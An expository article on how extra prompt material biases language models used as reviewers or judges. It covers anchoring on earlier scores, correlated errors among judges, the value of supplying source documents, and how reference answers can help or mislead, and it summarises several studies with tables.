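# How background material biases language models used as reviewers

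## What a reviewing model is shown, and when that counts as contamination

A judge model, or reviewer, is a large language model that assesses a piece of work by scoring it, accepting or rejecting it, or finding its errors. The work may be an essay, a program, another model's answer or the record of a software agent's run. Language models now produce text much faster than people can read it, so companies and researchers have handed much of the checking to other models. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reported guidance in which Google told organisations that such judges "are not objective arbiters of truth", and listed faults such as a preference for longer answers.

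Most of the faults on Google's list come from the work and how it looks on the page. But a reviewer's prompt usually contains more than the work. It may include source documents, the author's instructions, a score from an earlier round or a colleague's comment. Everything in the prompt besides the work and the criteria is background material. A reviewer needs some of it, such as the original article when checking whether a summary misreports it. Other material is irrelevant to the work's quality but can still change the verdict.

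### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A language model takes in a sequence of text and continues it piece by piece, and the probability of each new piece depends on everything before it. To make a reviewer out of such a model, a developer writes a prompt containing the rubric (the written criteria), the work under review and any background that seems useful, and reads the continuation as the verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

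E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the work, C is its context (the prompt template and any earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two, P is the probability distribution that the model defines over possible continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. The model has no separate compartment for material that is there "just for information". In a typical scoring template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), bracketed headings divide the question from the response, but the headings are only more text in the same sequence. Training can teach a model to give the parts different weights. Nothing guarantees that an irrelevant part gets a weight of zero.

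The earlier conversation in C is easy to overlook. If a developer asks a model to check its own work in the chat where it wrote that work, the whole exchange is part of the reviewer's input. The alternative is a fresh session, which is a new model call that includes nothing from that conversation.

Reviews come in a few formats. In a scoring review the model gives a number. For example, in one template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the model rates a news summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, with the article supplied. In a pass/fail review it answers yes or no, for instance on whether the article supports a given sentence. In an error-finding review it lists complaints, each ideally with the offending passage and a reason, and a complaint about something that is not an error is a false positive. Many developers also have a model pick the better of two pieces of work, which raises the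 same issues. Somebody often sets a pass mark that turns scores into pass/fail decisions, and near that mark a small change in score can reverse the decision.

### A definition of contamination

Let y be the work and w its source material, meaning whatever the work had to respect: the article behind a summary, the retrieved passages behind an answer, the user's requirements for a program. Whether y is acceptable depends on the two together, and Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, accordingly write acceptability as a function a(y, w). Let J be the reviewer's verdict and c one extra item in the prompt. If c does not bear on whether y is acceptable given w, the contamination effect of c is

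E[J(y, w, c)] − E[J(y, w)]

Here E[ ] is an average over repeated runs, because a model that samples its words can score the same text differently each time. An independent reviewer has an effect of zero. Suppose a summary averages 4.2 out of 5 over a hundred runs, and 3.8 over another hundred in which the prompt also mentions a low score from last week. The effect is −0.4, which moves the average from a pass to a fail if the pass mark is 4. For pass/fail reviews, the effect is the change in the pass rate, and for error-finding reviews, it is the change in the number of complaints.

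The difference between the two averages is a verdict shift, which one can measure for any material. The shift counts as contamination only when c is irrelevant in the sense above. An output-only reviewer lacks the source material, so adding the article to its prompt should change its verdicts. Kumar and colleagues ran that comparison with the model, prompt and rubric held constant, and the shift they measured is the value of the added information.

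Someone has to decide what is relevant before measuring anything. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines bias as a direct causal effect that is considered unjustified, and adds that data alone cannot settle whether an effect is justified. For example, an experiment can show that mentioning the author's deadline raises a reviewer's scores by a third of a point, but whether the deadline should count depends on what the review is for.

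Once that decision is made, a reviewer's independence can be tested. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers the same texts under three prompts. The first held only the task, the answer and the rubric; the second added that the text was a revision; the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random, always from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. An independent reviewer would give the same mean score under all three prompts.

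*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) applied the same logic to other agents' opinions by having each judge rate an identical answer with and without them. The paper compares this to clinical trials, where the people assessing patients often do not know who received which treatment. The judges' ratings moved in opposite directions. A mean effect near zero, taken over several judges or many pieces of work, can therefore hide large shifts that cancel out, so some experiments also report a harmful flip rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the material is present. An effect of zero also does not prove competence, because a reviewer that passes everything is unaffected by the material too.

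"Contamination" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in that sense, for test questions or close variants of them that appear in a model's training data and inflate its results. Editing a prompt does not remove that kind of leakage, because it happens during training. This section is about context contamination, which enters with the prompt and disappears when the offending item is deleted.

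### Sorting the inputs for one summary

When a model reviews whether a summary of a news article is accurate and fit for its purpose, its prompt might plausibly include seven things.

| Input | Does it bear on acceptability? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The article | Yes | It is the source material; accuracy means accuracy to this text |
| The rubric | Yes | It sets out what "acceptable" means |
| A reference summary | Not by itself | It is one acceptable answer among many |
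| The author's prompt | In part | Requirements count; the rest does not |
| An earlier score | No | The summary is as accurate as it was before anyone scored it |
| A colleague's note | Only through what it points to | The reviewer can check a specific claim against the article |
| The author's name | No | The same words are equally accurate from anyone |

The middle rows cause the trouble in practice. If the author's prompt specified eighty words for schoolchildren, a 300-word summary for specialists fails, so that part of the prompt belongs in w. The same prompt may also include remarks that belong in c, such as that the author is in a hurry or that a previous version was well received. Withholding the whole of such a mixed document removes requirements that the reviewer needs.

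A colleague's note may likewise point the reviewer to a fact it can verify, as in "The article gives Tuesday, the summary has Thursday," or only give an opinion, as in "Looks fine to me." The first note does not make the summary any worse, but a reviewer that had missed the date will now catch the error. That note still carries some risk, since the reviewer may accept the complaint without checking the article.

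The reference summary is the hardest material to classify as contamination or not. When a task has one right answer, a reference is nearly enough to judge a response. But an article has many good summaries, and a reviewer may mark one down for differing from the reference even if it is entirely faithful to the article.

Common descriptions of the judge set-up do not require this sorting. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists four inputs for a judge: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and optional references. Reviewers also receive earlier scores and authors' names, which fit none of the four. Relevant material can just as easily be left out. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge templates have no slot for the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or the policy that the reviewed system had to follow.

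### Anchoring in people

The best-known evidence that an irrelevant number can shift a judgement comes from human subjects. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman called it anchoring. Here, an anchor is any score, label or opinion that pulls a later judgement toward itself.

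Estimates of a percentage that hardly anyone knows are easy to bias, but reviewing is a different task. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, studied a task closer to reviewing. They had 12,041 researchers rate the quality of papers they had cited, from 1 to 100. Some participants first had to say whether the quality was above or below a random access code for the questionnaire. A code ten points higher raised the rating by about one point, and still by 0.7 points when the invitation had revealed that the code served as an anchor. This effect is much weaker than that of the wheel of fortune, which moved estimates by more than three points for every ten. Familiarity with the paper gave no measurable protection. In an earlier survey by the same group, participants only typed in the code without comparing anything to it, and it had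 no effect, so for people it may matter whether they have to engage with the number.

Anchoring also appears in language models. Seven of the eight that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, gave lower scores when the prompt contained the random low score. But anchoring is a name for a pattern in the answers, and models may not show it for the same reasons people do. Psychologists still disagree about what produces it in people.

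### What a second opinion is worth

Outside experiments, an earlier score is seldom random. A competent first reviewer's verdict is evidence about the work, so a second reviewer that relies on it may become more accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge something similar for people, citing research in which seeing earlier scores helped noisy human raters calibrate. This is a fair objection to requiring that an earlier score have no effect on the second review. But if the second review relies on the first, anyone who reads both will count the first verdict twice.

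Suppose half of all submitted works are flawed, so the odds that any one of them is flawed are 1:1. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time calls 80% of flawed works flawed, and 20% of sound ones. A verdict of "flawed" is four times as likely for a flawed work as for a sound one, so it raises the odds to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second reviewer is equally accurate, makes errors unrelated to the first's, and also says "flawed", the odds quadruple again to 16:1, or about 94%. If the second reviewer copies the first, it would agree whether or not the work was flawed, so the probability stays at 80%.

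Partial copying also makes the second review much less informative. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently otherwise, its agreement raises the odds only to 6:1, about 86%, which loses more than half of the gain from independent agreement. Copying also removes disagreements that would warn the reader. After a first verdict of "flawed", an independent second reviewer would disagree in 32% of cases, and each disagreement would return the probability to 50%, but a reviewer that always copies never disagrees. Deferring doesn't make a weaker reviewer more useful either. A reviewer that is right 70% of the time can raise its own accuracy to 80% by copying, but its verdict then adds no information, whereas its independent agreement would have raised the probability to about 90%.

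The two reviewers can miss the same flaws without seeing each other's verdicts. This tends to happen when both prompts contain the same reassuring note from the author and the note sways both reviewers. Tversky and Kahneman described how redundant inputs make people more confident in their predictions but make those predictions less accurate than independent inputs would.

The figure of 94% is in any case a best case, because models share errors even when their prompts contain no hint of another verdict. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the two 80% reviewers above shared errors to that degree, they would both be right in about 73% of cases and both wrong in about 13%,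 and their agreement would mean a probability of about 85%. (This applies the measured correlation to the example; Hossain and colleagues did not test reviewers of that accuracy.)

Adding more reviewers helps less than one would expect, because models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts k judges with an average error correlation of r into k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. With r at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99%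 of the time. The test was hard because it used sentence pairs on which people themselves disagree, and results may be better on other tasks. But the overlap in errors here came from the models and the questions, so removing material from a prompt would only keep the prompt from adding to it.

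## What a reviewer misses without the source material

Withholding irrelevant material protects a reviewer's independence, but withholding the source material hides some errors that a reviewer can find only by checking the answer against it. Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a public collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked for the average cost of adding a storey to a home. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not work out a figure from them. The annotators marked this reply as an error because one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $400 or $500.

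Kumar and colleagues showed a judge model the reply alone in three runs, and it found nothing wrong each time. When the same model also had the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the range. The reply reads well and declines to guess, which would have been right if the passages had lacked the answer.

Reading the reply more carefully would not have helped. The reply is unacceptable given these three passages, but it would be acceptable given three others that never mention cost. An output-only reviewer receives the same prompt in both cases, so any verdict it gives is wrong in one of them. Knowing what builders charge would hardly help, since the reply makes a claim about the passages. General knowledge is more useful against a false statement about the world, such as a wrong date for a famous event. People face the same limit. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports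 that physicians who reviewed clinical notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted.

### The same reviewers with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues tested how much the source material matters in general by having models review the same items with and without it, changing nothing else. The rubric named the kinds of error to look for, so the models had that guidance even when they saw only the output.

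One set of items came from FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which each sentence is labeled as factually correct or incorrect. Without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of incorrect sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences left unflagged, was (93% + 20%) / 2, or 0.565. A reviewer that flags everything or flags at random scores 0.5. With the article, the same model flagged 84% of the incorrect sentences and 31% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.769.

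On FRANK, the only benefit of giving the model the article was fewer false positives. The model caught slightly fewer errors with the article than without it. A reviewer without the source can therefore pass a bad reply, as in the house example, or object to nearly everything. A human-written reference summary did not make up for the missing article.

Kumar and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 claims from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pairs claims with documents and includes human labels for whether each document supports its claim. Without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587. With them, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. In this test, providing the documents improved accuracy much more than switching to a more expensive model. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as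 Gemini, but without the documents it scored 0.587 to Gemini's 0.575, while Gemini with the documents scored 0.795.

On RAGTruth, the reviewers had to quote the faulty text, and Kumar and colleagues scored the quotations with RAGTruth's own method, which gives an F1 score of up to 1. The score combines the share of the quoted text that annotators had also marked with the share of the marked text that the reviewer quoted.

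| Reviewer | F1 without the passages | F1 with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The most capable model without the passages did worse than the cheapest model with them. A more capable model did help on this test, but mostly when it had the passages to compare the answer with. Adding the user's question to the output-only prompt changed the scores by less than 0.02, which matters because many deployed reviewers see only the question and the answer. Even with the passages, the reviewers in this test flagged between a quarter and a little over half of the text in answers that contained no errors.

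The stronger model failed to close the gap because the missing information was not in its prompt. Three models are too few to show how good output-only review can get, and Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a plateau over a narrow range. Newer models may have learned enough to catch more false statements unaided, but they still cannot determine what a particular set of retrieved passages contains unless the prompt includes them.

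Adding a detector for contradictions within the answer did not help either. When Kumar and colleagues did this, the share of errors that the output-only reviewer found fell from 65% to 30%. The faulty answers contradicted their sources but were internally consistent.

The source material sometimes helped little or made the reviews worse. For summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the model could not use so much text. For translations from English into German and Russian, supplying the English original reduced the share of errors found by 7 and 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it drew the model's attention to meaning and away from other faults. They had sorted 49 categories of error in advance by where the evidence for them lies. The source raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average when the evidence was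 wholly outside the work, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was wholly within it. For a check of grammar alone, it may well be better to leave the source out.

Some of these numbers depend on how free-text complaints are matched to marked errors. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, a small language model did the matching, and the number found rose from 366 without the source to 514 with it. The gain disappeared under a stricter rule based on overlapping quotations, because that rule also credits a reviewer that quotes almost everything. The LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 scores above don't involve this matching. The FRANK scores do, but an earlier FRANK run under the stricter rule gave similar results, 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

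### When a system acts on the complaints

A person can ignore a bad complaint. Many automated systems send the reviewer's complaints straight back to the model that wrote the work and have it revise. Kumar and colleagues tested what this does when the reviewer lacks the source, using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, letter case or the use of certain keywords. The source material here is the instruction itself. The experiment went as follows:

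1. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which together had to satisfy 1,664 constraints. They satisfied 84% of them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each response and listed its complaints. The output-only version of this reviewer saw the response and nothing else.
3. The model that had written the response revised it in light of the complaints, with the original instruction still available.
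4. The benchmark's program checked all the constraints again, so no language model graded the outcome.

The output-only reviewer's complaints led the writers to fix 90 constraints and break 331, and the pass rate fell from 84% to 70%. In a control condition, the writers were only told to revise, without any complaints. They fixed 98 constraints and broke 56, and the pass rate rose to 87%. With complaints, the writers therefore broke about six times as many constraints and fixed no more. In 185 of the 331 cases, the reviewer had complained about a constraint that the response already satisfied, and the writer then broke it. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

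Further rounds of revision with the output-only reviewer lowered the pass rate more. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Over three rounds, it rose to about 93% when the reviewer had the instruction and about 90% when writers were told only to revise. Limiting writers to the output-only reviewer's most severe complaint reduced the single-round drop from 10 points to 4.

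A reviewer that has never seen the task is an extreme case. Few developers would build one on purpose, though some come close by putting requirements in a system prompt that the reviewer never receives. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by giving the reviewer the user's request with all the checkable requirements removed. Its complaints led to 28 fixes and 66 breakages on the 300 responses, a loss of 8 points that left the pass rate about 14 points below the control.

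They also ran the loop on two other tasks with Llama-3.1-8B as the writer. In HaluEval, the writer answered factual questions, and the output-only reviewer saw the question and the answer but not the supporting text. In GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the reviewer saw the worked solution but not the problem.

| After one round of revision | IFEval: constraints satisfied | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
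|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from the output-only reviewer | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from the source-informed reviewer | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Failures reported by the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

HaluEval is the closest of the three to an ordinary deployed reviewer, but its result is much weaker. The output-only reviewer's complaints lowered the score by 3.7 points, but telling the writer to revise without any complaints lowered it by 3.0, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. The evidence that such complaints are worse than none therefore comes from cases where the reviewer lacked the requirements. This result does not extend to a reviewer that lacks only the evidence. On GSM8K, the bare instruction to revise did by far the most harm, breaking 69 of 265 correct solutions. One likely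 reason is that it made the writer revise every solution, whereas a reviewer with no complaints left the solution unchanged.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the reviewer, the complaints it made without the source also lowered all three scores, by 9.2 points on IFEval, 7.3 on HaluEval and 3.7 on GSM8K, though the GSM8K loss was within the margin of error, as it was with Gemini. With the source, Haiku's complaints raised the scores by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Gemini's complaints with the source had raised the HaluEval score only a little and lowered the GSM8K score by 2 points. Only about a fifth of its GSM8K complaints were correct, even when it could read the problem. The benefit of having the source therefore depended on the reviewer.

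These experiments call for caution, partly because the writers in the revision loops were small models, and a stronger writer might reject a complaint that contradicts its instructions. The runs with hidden requirements and with Haiku as reviewer were exploratory additions to the original plan. Before the planned runs, Kumar and colleagues had committed to 83 predictions, mostly with numerical thresholds. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their thresholds and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they had derived from a theory of control systems failed. The predictions that held up were mainly qualitative contrasts, including the one between reviewers with and without the source. But the record of the predictions is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when the authors made them. All three authors work at a company, Hosho.

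### Reviewers that have the source and misuse it

A model may fail to use the source properly even when it has it. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a test in which the reviewer always has the source material and must choose the better of two responses. The reviewer should first check whether a response rightly answers or rightly declines to answer, then compare the two on faithfulness to the source, completeness and concision, in that order. Each of the test's 2,000 pairs differs on one of these points.

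Xu and colleagues ran every pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time, and counted a verdict as correct only if the model chose the better response both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of the twenty models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.9% and GPT-4o 45.8%. Part of the shortfall was inconsistency, since o1 chose the better response in at least one order 68.3% of the time.

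The average combines very different results across tasks. o1 preferred a real answer to a refusal in 96% of pairs when the passages contained the answer, but preferred the refusal in only 48% when they did not. A model like that would probably have caught the error in the house example, but it would also have rejected the same reply in many cases where the reply was correct.

When judging faithfulness, o1 scored 84% on answers to questions but 59% on summaries, whose sources were about four times as long. MiniCheck-7B, a small model built only to check claims against a document, scored 70% on the summaries. The lowest scores were for judging conciseness, where o1 scored 15% on question answering. These low scores may partly reflect taste, because both responses in those pairs were faithful and a reviewer could reasonably prefer the longer one for its extra detail.

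Reviewers sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For six of the models, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations and check whether the reviewer had based its decision on the relevant criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only correct verdicts that passed this check were counted. A person who relies on a reviewer's stated reasons, for instance to decide what to revise, should therefore expect more errors than someone who uses only the verdicts.

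These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer results on the benchmark mostly concern small models. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and found most of them only slightly better than chance. Its figures are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because chance was 50% and it mostly compared the probability a model gave to each response instead of asking for a verdict. Training on pairs of responses, one better grounded than the other, raised one model, Ministral-8B, from 56.8% to 72.7%, and its score on recognising correct refusals rose from 30% to 78%. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and Ribeiro, 2025) had used about 4,000 examples of this kind to train models that beat much larger ones by 15.5 points. Small models can evidently learn to use a source, though general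 training had not taught them to do it well.

There is less evidence on the strongest recent models. *EJAI* (2026), which presents a system for questions about data centres and environmental justice, used GPT-6-Astra to check whether claims were faithful to the retrieved evidence. On a sample of 185 claims, GPT-6-Astra agreed with human raters 85.1% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. The much older GPT-4o agreed with the raters 90.0% of the time, but a reviewer that approved every claim would have scored about the same, because the raters considered only 9.5% of the claims unsupported. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of the claims and GPT-6-Astra 13.5%. The agreement rates therefore don't establish which model was the better reviewer, and balanced accuracy would have been a more useful measure.

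How much the source material helps also depends on what the model already knows. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, classify user requests as safe or unsafe. Some requests contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score on these requests by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models already understood them. The models also tended not to change their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from what they had learned in training. A reviewer given an unusual policy may therefore still apply the usual one.

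### Questions that depend on who is asking

Sometimes the missing source material is a fact about the user. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that lists the benefits of antioxidants may suit most people but be unacceptable for someone with high blood pressure. Malaviya and colleagues point out that a request to explain transformers could be about neural networks, films or electrical equipment. A reviewer that sees only the question and the answer has to guess which user to judge for.

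*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some queries in more than one category. For 1,881 queries that three models all labeled underspecified, the researchers had models write follow-up questions and plausible answers, such as the budget for a trip or the dietary restrictions of someone baking a pie. Human validators rated about 76% of the sampled follow-up questions as important. The researchers then compared verdicts from judges with and without this information.

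In one comparison, only the judges received the information about the user, and the responses stayed the same. A panel of five models preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the information, with the rest ties, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when they had it. Most evaluations leave out the information that reversed this ranking. Human judges favoured Gemini-1.5-Flash both times, by 49% to 40% without the information and 51% to 41% with it. They preferred GPT-4o only when the two systems had also received the information before writing. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check the stated requirements one by one and so give more weight to small differences in how well a response meets them.

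The information also made judges agree more. When model judges compared Claude-3.5-Sonnet with Llama-3.1-405B, their agreement rose from 64% to 75%, again with the responses unchanged. Judges of both kinds also gave fewer reasons based on style and more based on content. Higher agreement does not prove higher accuracy, since judges who use the same list of requirements will tend to agree whether or not the list is right. The lists also described invented users, so the results show that a verdict can depend on who is asking but don't establish which verdict was correct for the person who wrote the query. A developer who knows that person's requirements can give the reviewer those instead.

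## When reference answers and extra documents mislead the reviewer

Many evaluation pipelines already store a reference answer for each task, so developers often put it in the reviewer's prompt, either instead of a long source document or alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tested both options on FRANK, the collection of news summaries with a label for each sentence and a human-written reference summary for each article. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the same 310 summaries under four conditions.

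| Shown besides the summary under review | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Both | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the reviewer the article raised precision, the share of flagged sentences that were incorrect, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference then lowered it to 0.579, erasing 82% of the gain. With both texts, the reviewer caught more errors than with the article alone, but it also flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%. Providing only the reference was no better than giving the reviewer neither text, and the rise in false positives from 80% to 85% was within the margin of error.

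Kumar and colleagues suggest that a faithful sentence looks unsupported when the reference does not cover it. Suppose an article contains twenty facts worth reporting, and the reference and the summary under review each include five of them, chosen independently at random. On average, 1.25 of the summary's five facts will also be in the reference, so a reviewer that checks the summary against the reference will find three or four faithful sentences without support. Real summaries overlap more because their writers favour the same main points.

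This doesn't explain why a reviewer that also had the article failed to look the facts up. The proposed answer is that the reviewer relies mainly on the reference, because comparing two short texts of the same kind is easier than searching an article for a passage that may not exist. Both parts of the explanation are interpretation. The measurements show only that the false positive rate with both texts was much closer to the rate with the reference alone than to the rate with the article alone. A direct test would check whether the extra false positives fall mostly on sentences that the reference leaves out.

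The result was stable across two repeat runs, in which balanced accuracy with both texts was 0.619 and 0.627. But it comes from one model and one set of news summaries.

### One acceptable answer or many

The reference answer had the opposite effect on HaluEval's factual questions, each of which has one correct answer. Kumar and colleagues gave the same model 500 pairs, each with a correct answer and a made-up one. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the supporting text added, and 0.919 with the reference answer added instead. With both added, it was about 0.90.

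Part of this advantage arises because correct answers repeat the reference, which makes them easy to approve. The reviewer flagged only 4% of correct answers when it had the reference. The share of made-up answers it caught is a fairer comparison, and that was only slightly higher with the reference (88%) than with the supporting text (85%). This experiment was an exploratory addition to the original plan, though two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores.

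The difference between the two tasks comes from how many acceptable answers the source allows. If it allows only one, apart from wording, the reference is that answer, and a reviewer can judge any other answer by whether it means the same thing. If it allows many, a difference from the reference is not evidence of an error, so basing a verdict on the reference is risky.

Some judge prompts already reflect this distinction. For maths problems with a single final answer, the prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) tells the model to compare only the final results and not to work out the answer itself. For proofs, which can take many valid routes, the prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution" and tells the grader not to insist on the same steps or technique.

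Proofs are an intermediate case, since the reference is one route among several but also establishes what a solution has to achieve. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 United States olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7, each with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. They measured agreement with the expert grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

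The extra material raised kappa by 0.06 on average. Without it, no model reached a kappa above 0.53, while two human experts agreed at 0.76. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded worse with the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these smaller models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

The average gain may overstate how much a reference helps with proofs in general. Ospanov and colleagues made their flawed solutions by planting errors in the reference solutions, so the solutions under review always took the same approach as the reference. A student's correct proof that took a different approach would be a harder test. The models also received the reference and the marking scheme together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

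*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) avoids the first of these problems by using proofs that language models wrote. Without a reference or marking scheme, its grader gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. Adding both raised its grades for strong proofs by 0.8 points. Of the twenty proofs on which the two sets of grades differed most, 80% were polished but had fundamental errors. Polish apparently misleads a grader easily when it cannot solve the problem itself, and a reference solution gives it something to check the proof against.

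### References in open-ended comparisons

The rule about single answers has a substantial exception. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models, from Mistral-7B to Qwen-2.5-72B, on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. Most of the tasks were open-ended. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the eleven, wrote the references.

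With a common prompt and no reference, reviewers matched the human choice 72.3% of the time. Inserting the reference with little guidance on its use raised this to 74.0%, and the gain was also about two points in a second pair of prompts from earlier work. A prompt that explained in detail how to use the reference reached 79.1%. Some of that improvement came from better instructions in general, because a similar prompt by Shi and colleagues without a reference scored 73.7%. The reference and the guidance on using it therefore added about five points. Accuracy rose even on a dataset of summaries, from 71.0% to 74.5%.

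Two differences may explain why references helped here and hurt on FRANK. When a reviewer compares two responses, a habit of penalising departures from the reference affects both and partly cancels out, but in an error-finding review each departure can become a false positive. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues also found a benefit when the models scored one response at a time. A more important reason may be that GPT-4o's answers contained knowledge the weaker models lacked. A reviewer that already has the article gains much less from a summary of it.

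A cruder version of the prompt asked only which response was more similar to the reference, and it scored 77.7%. Much of the benefit could therefore come from matching responses to GPT-4o's. Such matching works as long as people prefer responses that resemble GPT-4o's, but it would penalise an unusual response that is better than the reference.

Leaving out the reference can also cause problems when a reviewer scores open-ended responses one at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that such scores bunch near the top of the scale. In pairs where GPT-4 had preferred one response, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave that response the higher score only 50.1% of the time and scored the two equally about 42.5% of the time. A reference may help a reviewer tell good responses from adequate ones, even when it is a poor guide to whether a particular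 sentence is wrong.

### References that are wrong

So far the references have been good answers. In practice some are wrong, because somebody made a mistake or because the facts have changed since. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied how thirteen models handle a reference that contradicts what they know. The experiment used questions from four datasets and went as follows:

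1. The researchers replaced each correct reference with a false one, either a random name or term of the same type or a plausible wrong answer that GPT-5 had written. They kept only false references that all thirteen models considered incorrect.
2. They prepared two candidate answers to each question, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false reference.
3. Each model judged both candidates against the original reference, then against the false one. Its instructions were to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference in the prompt.

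A model that follows these instructions accepts whichever candidate agrees with its reference and rejects the other. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the reference when the false references were random. SciQ, which contains science questions, produced the largest losses, while PopQA mostly contains questions about who did something.

| Reviewer | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, false reference | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, false reference |
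|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
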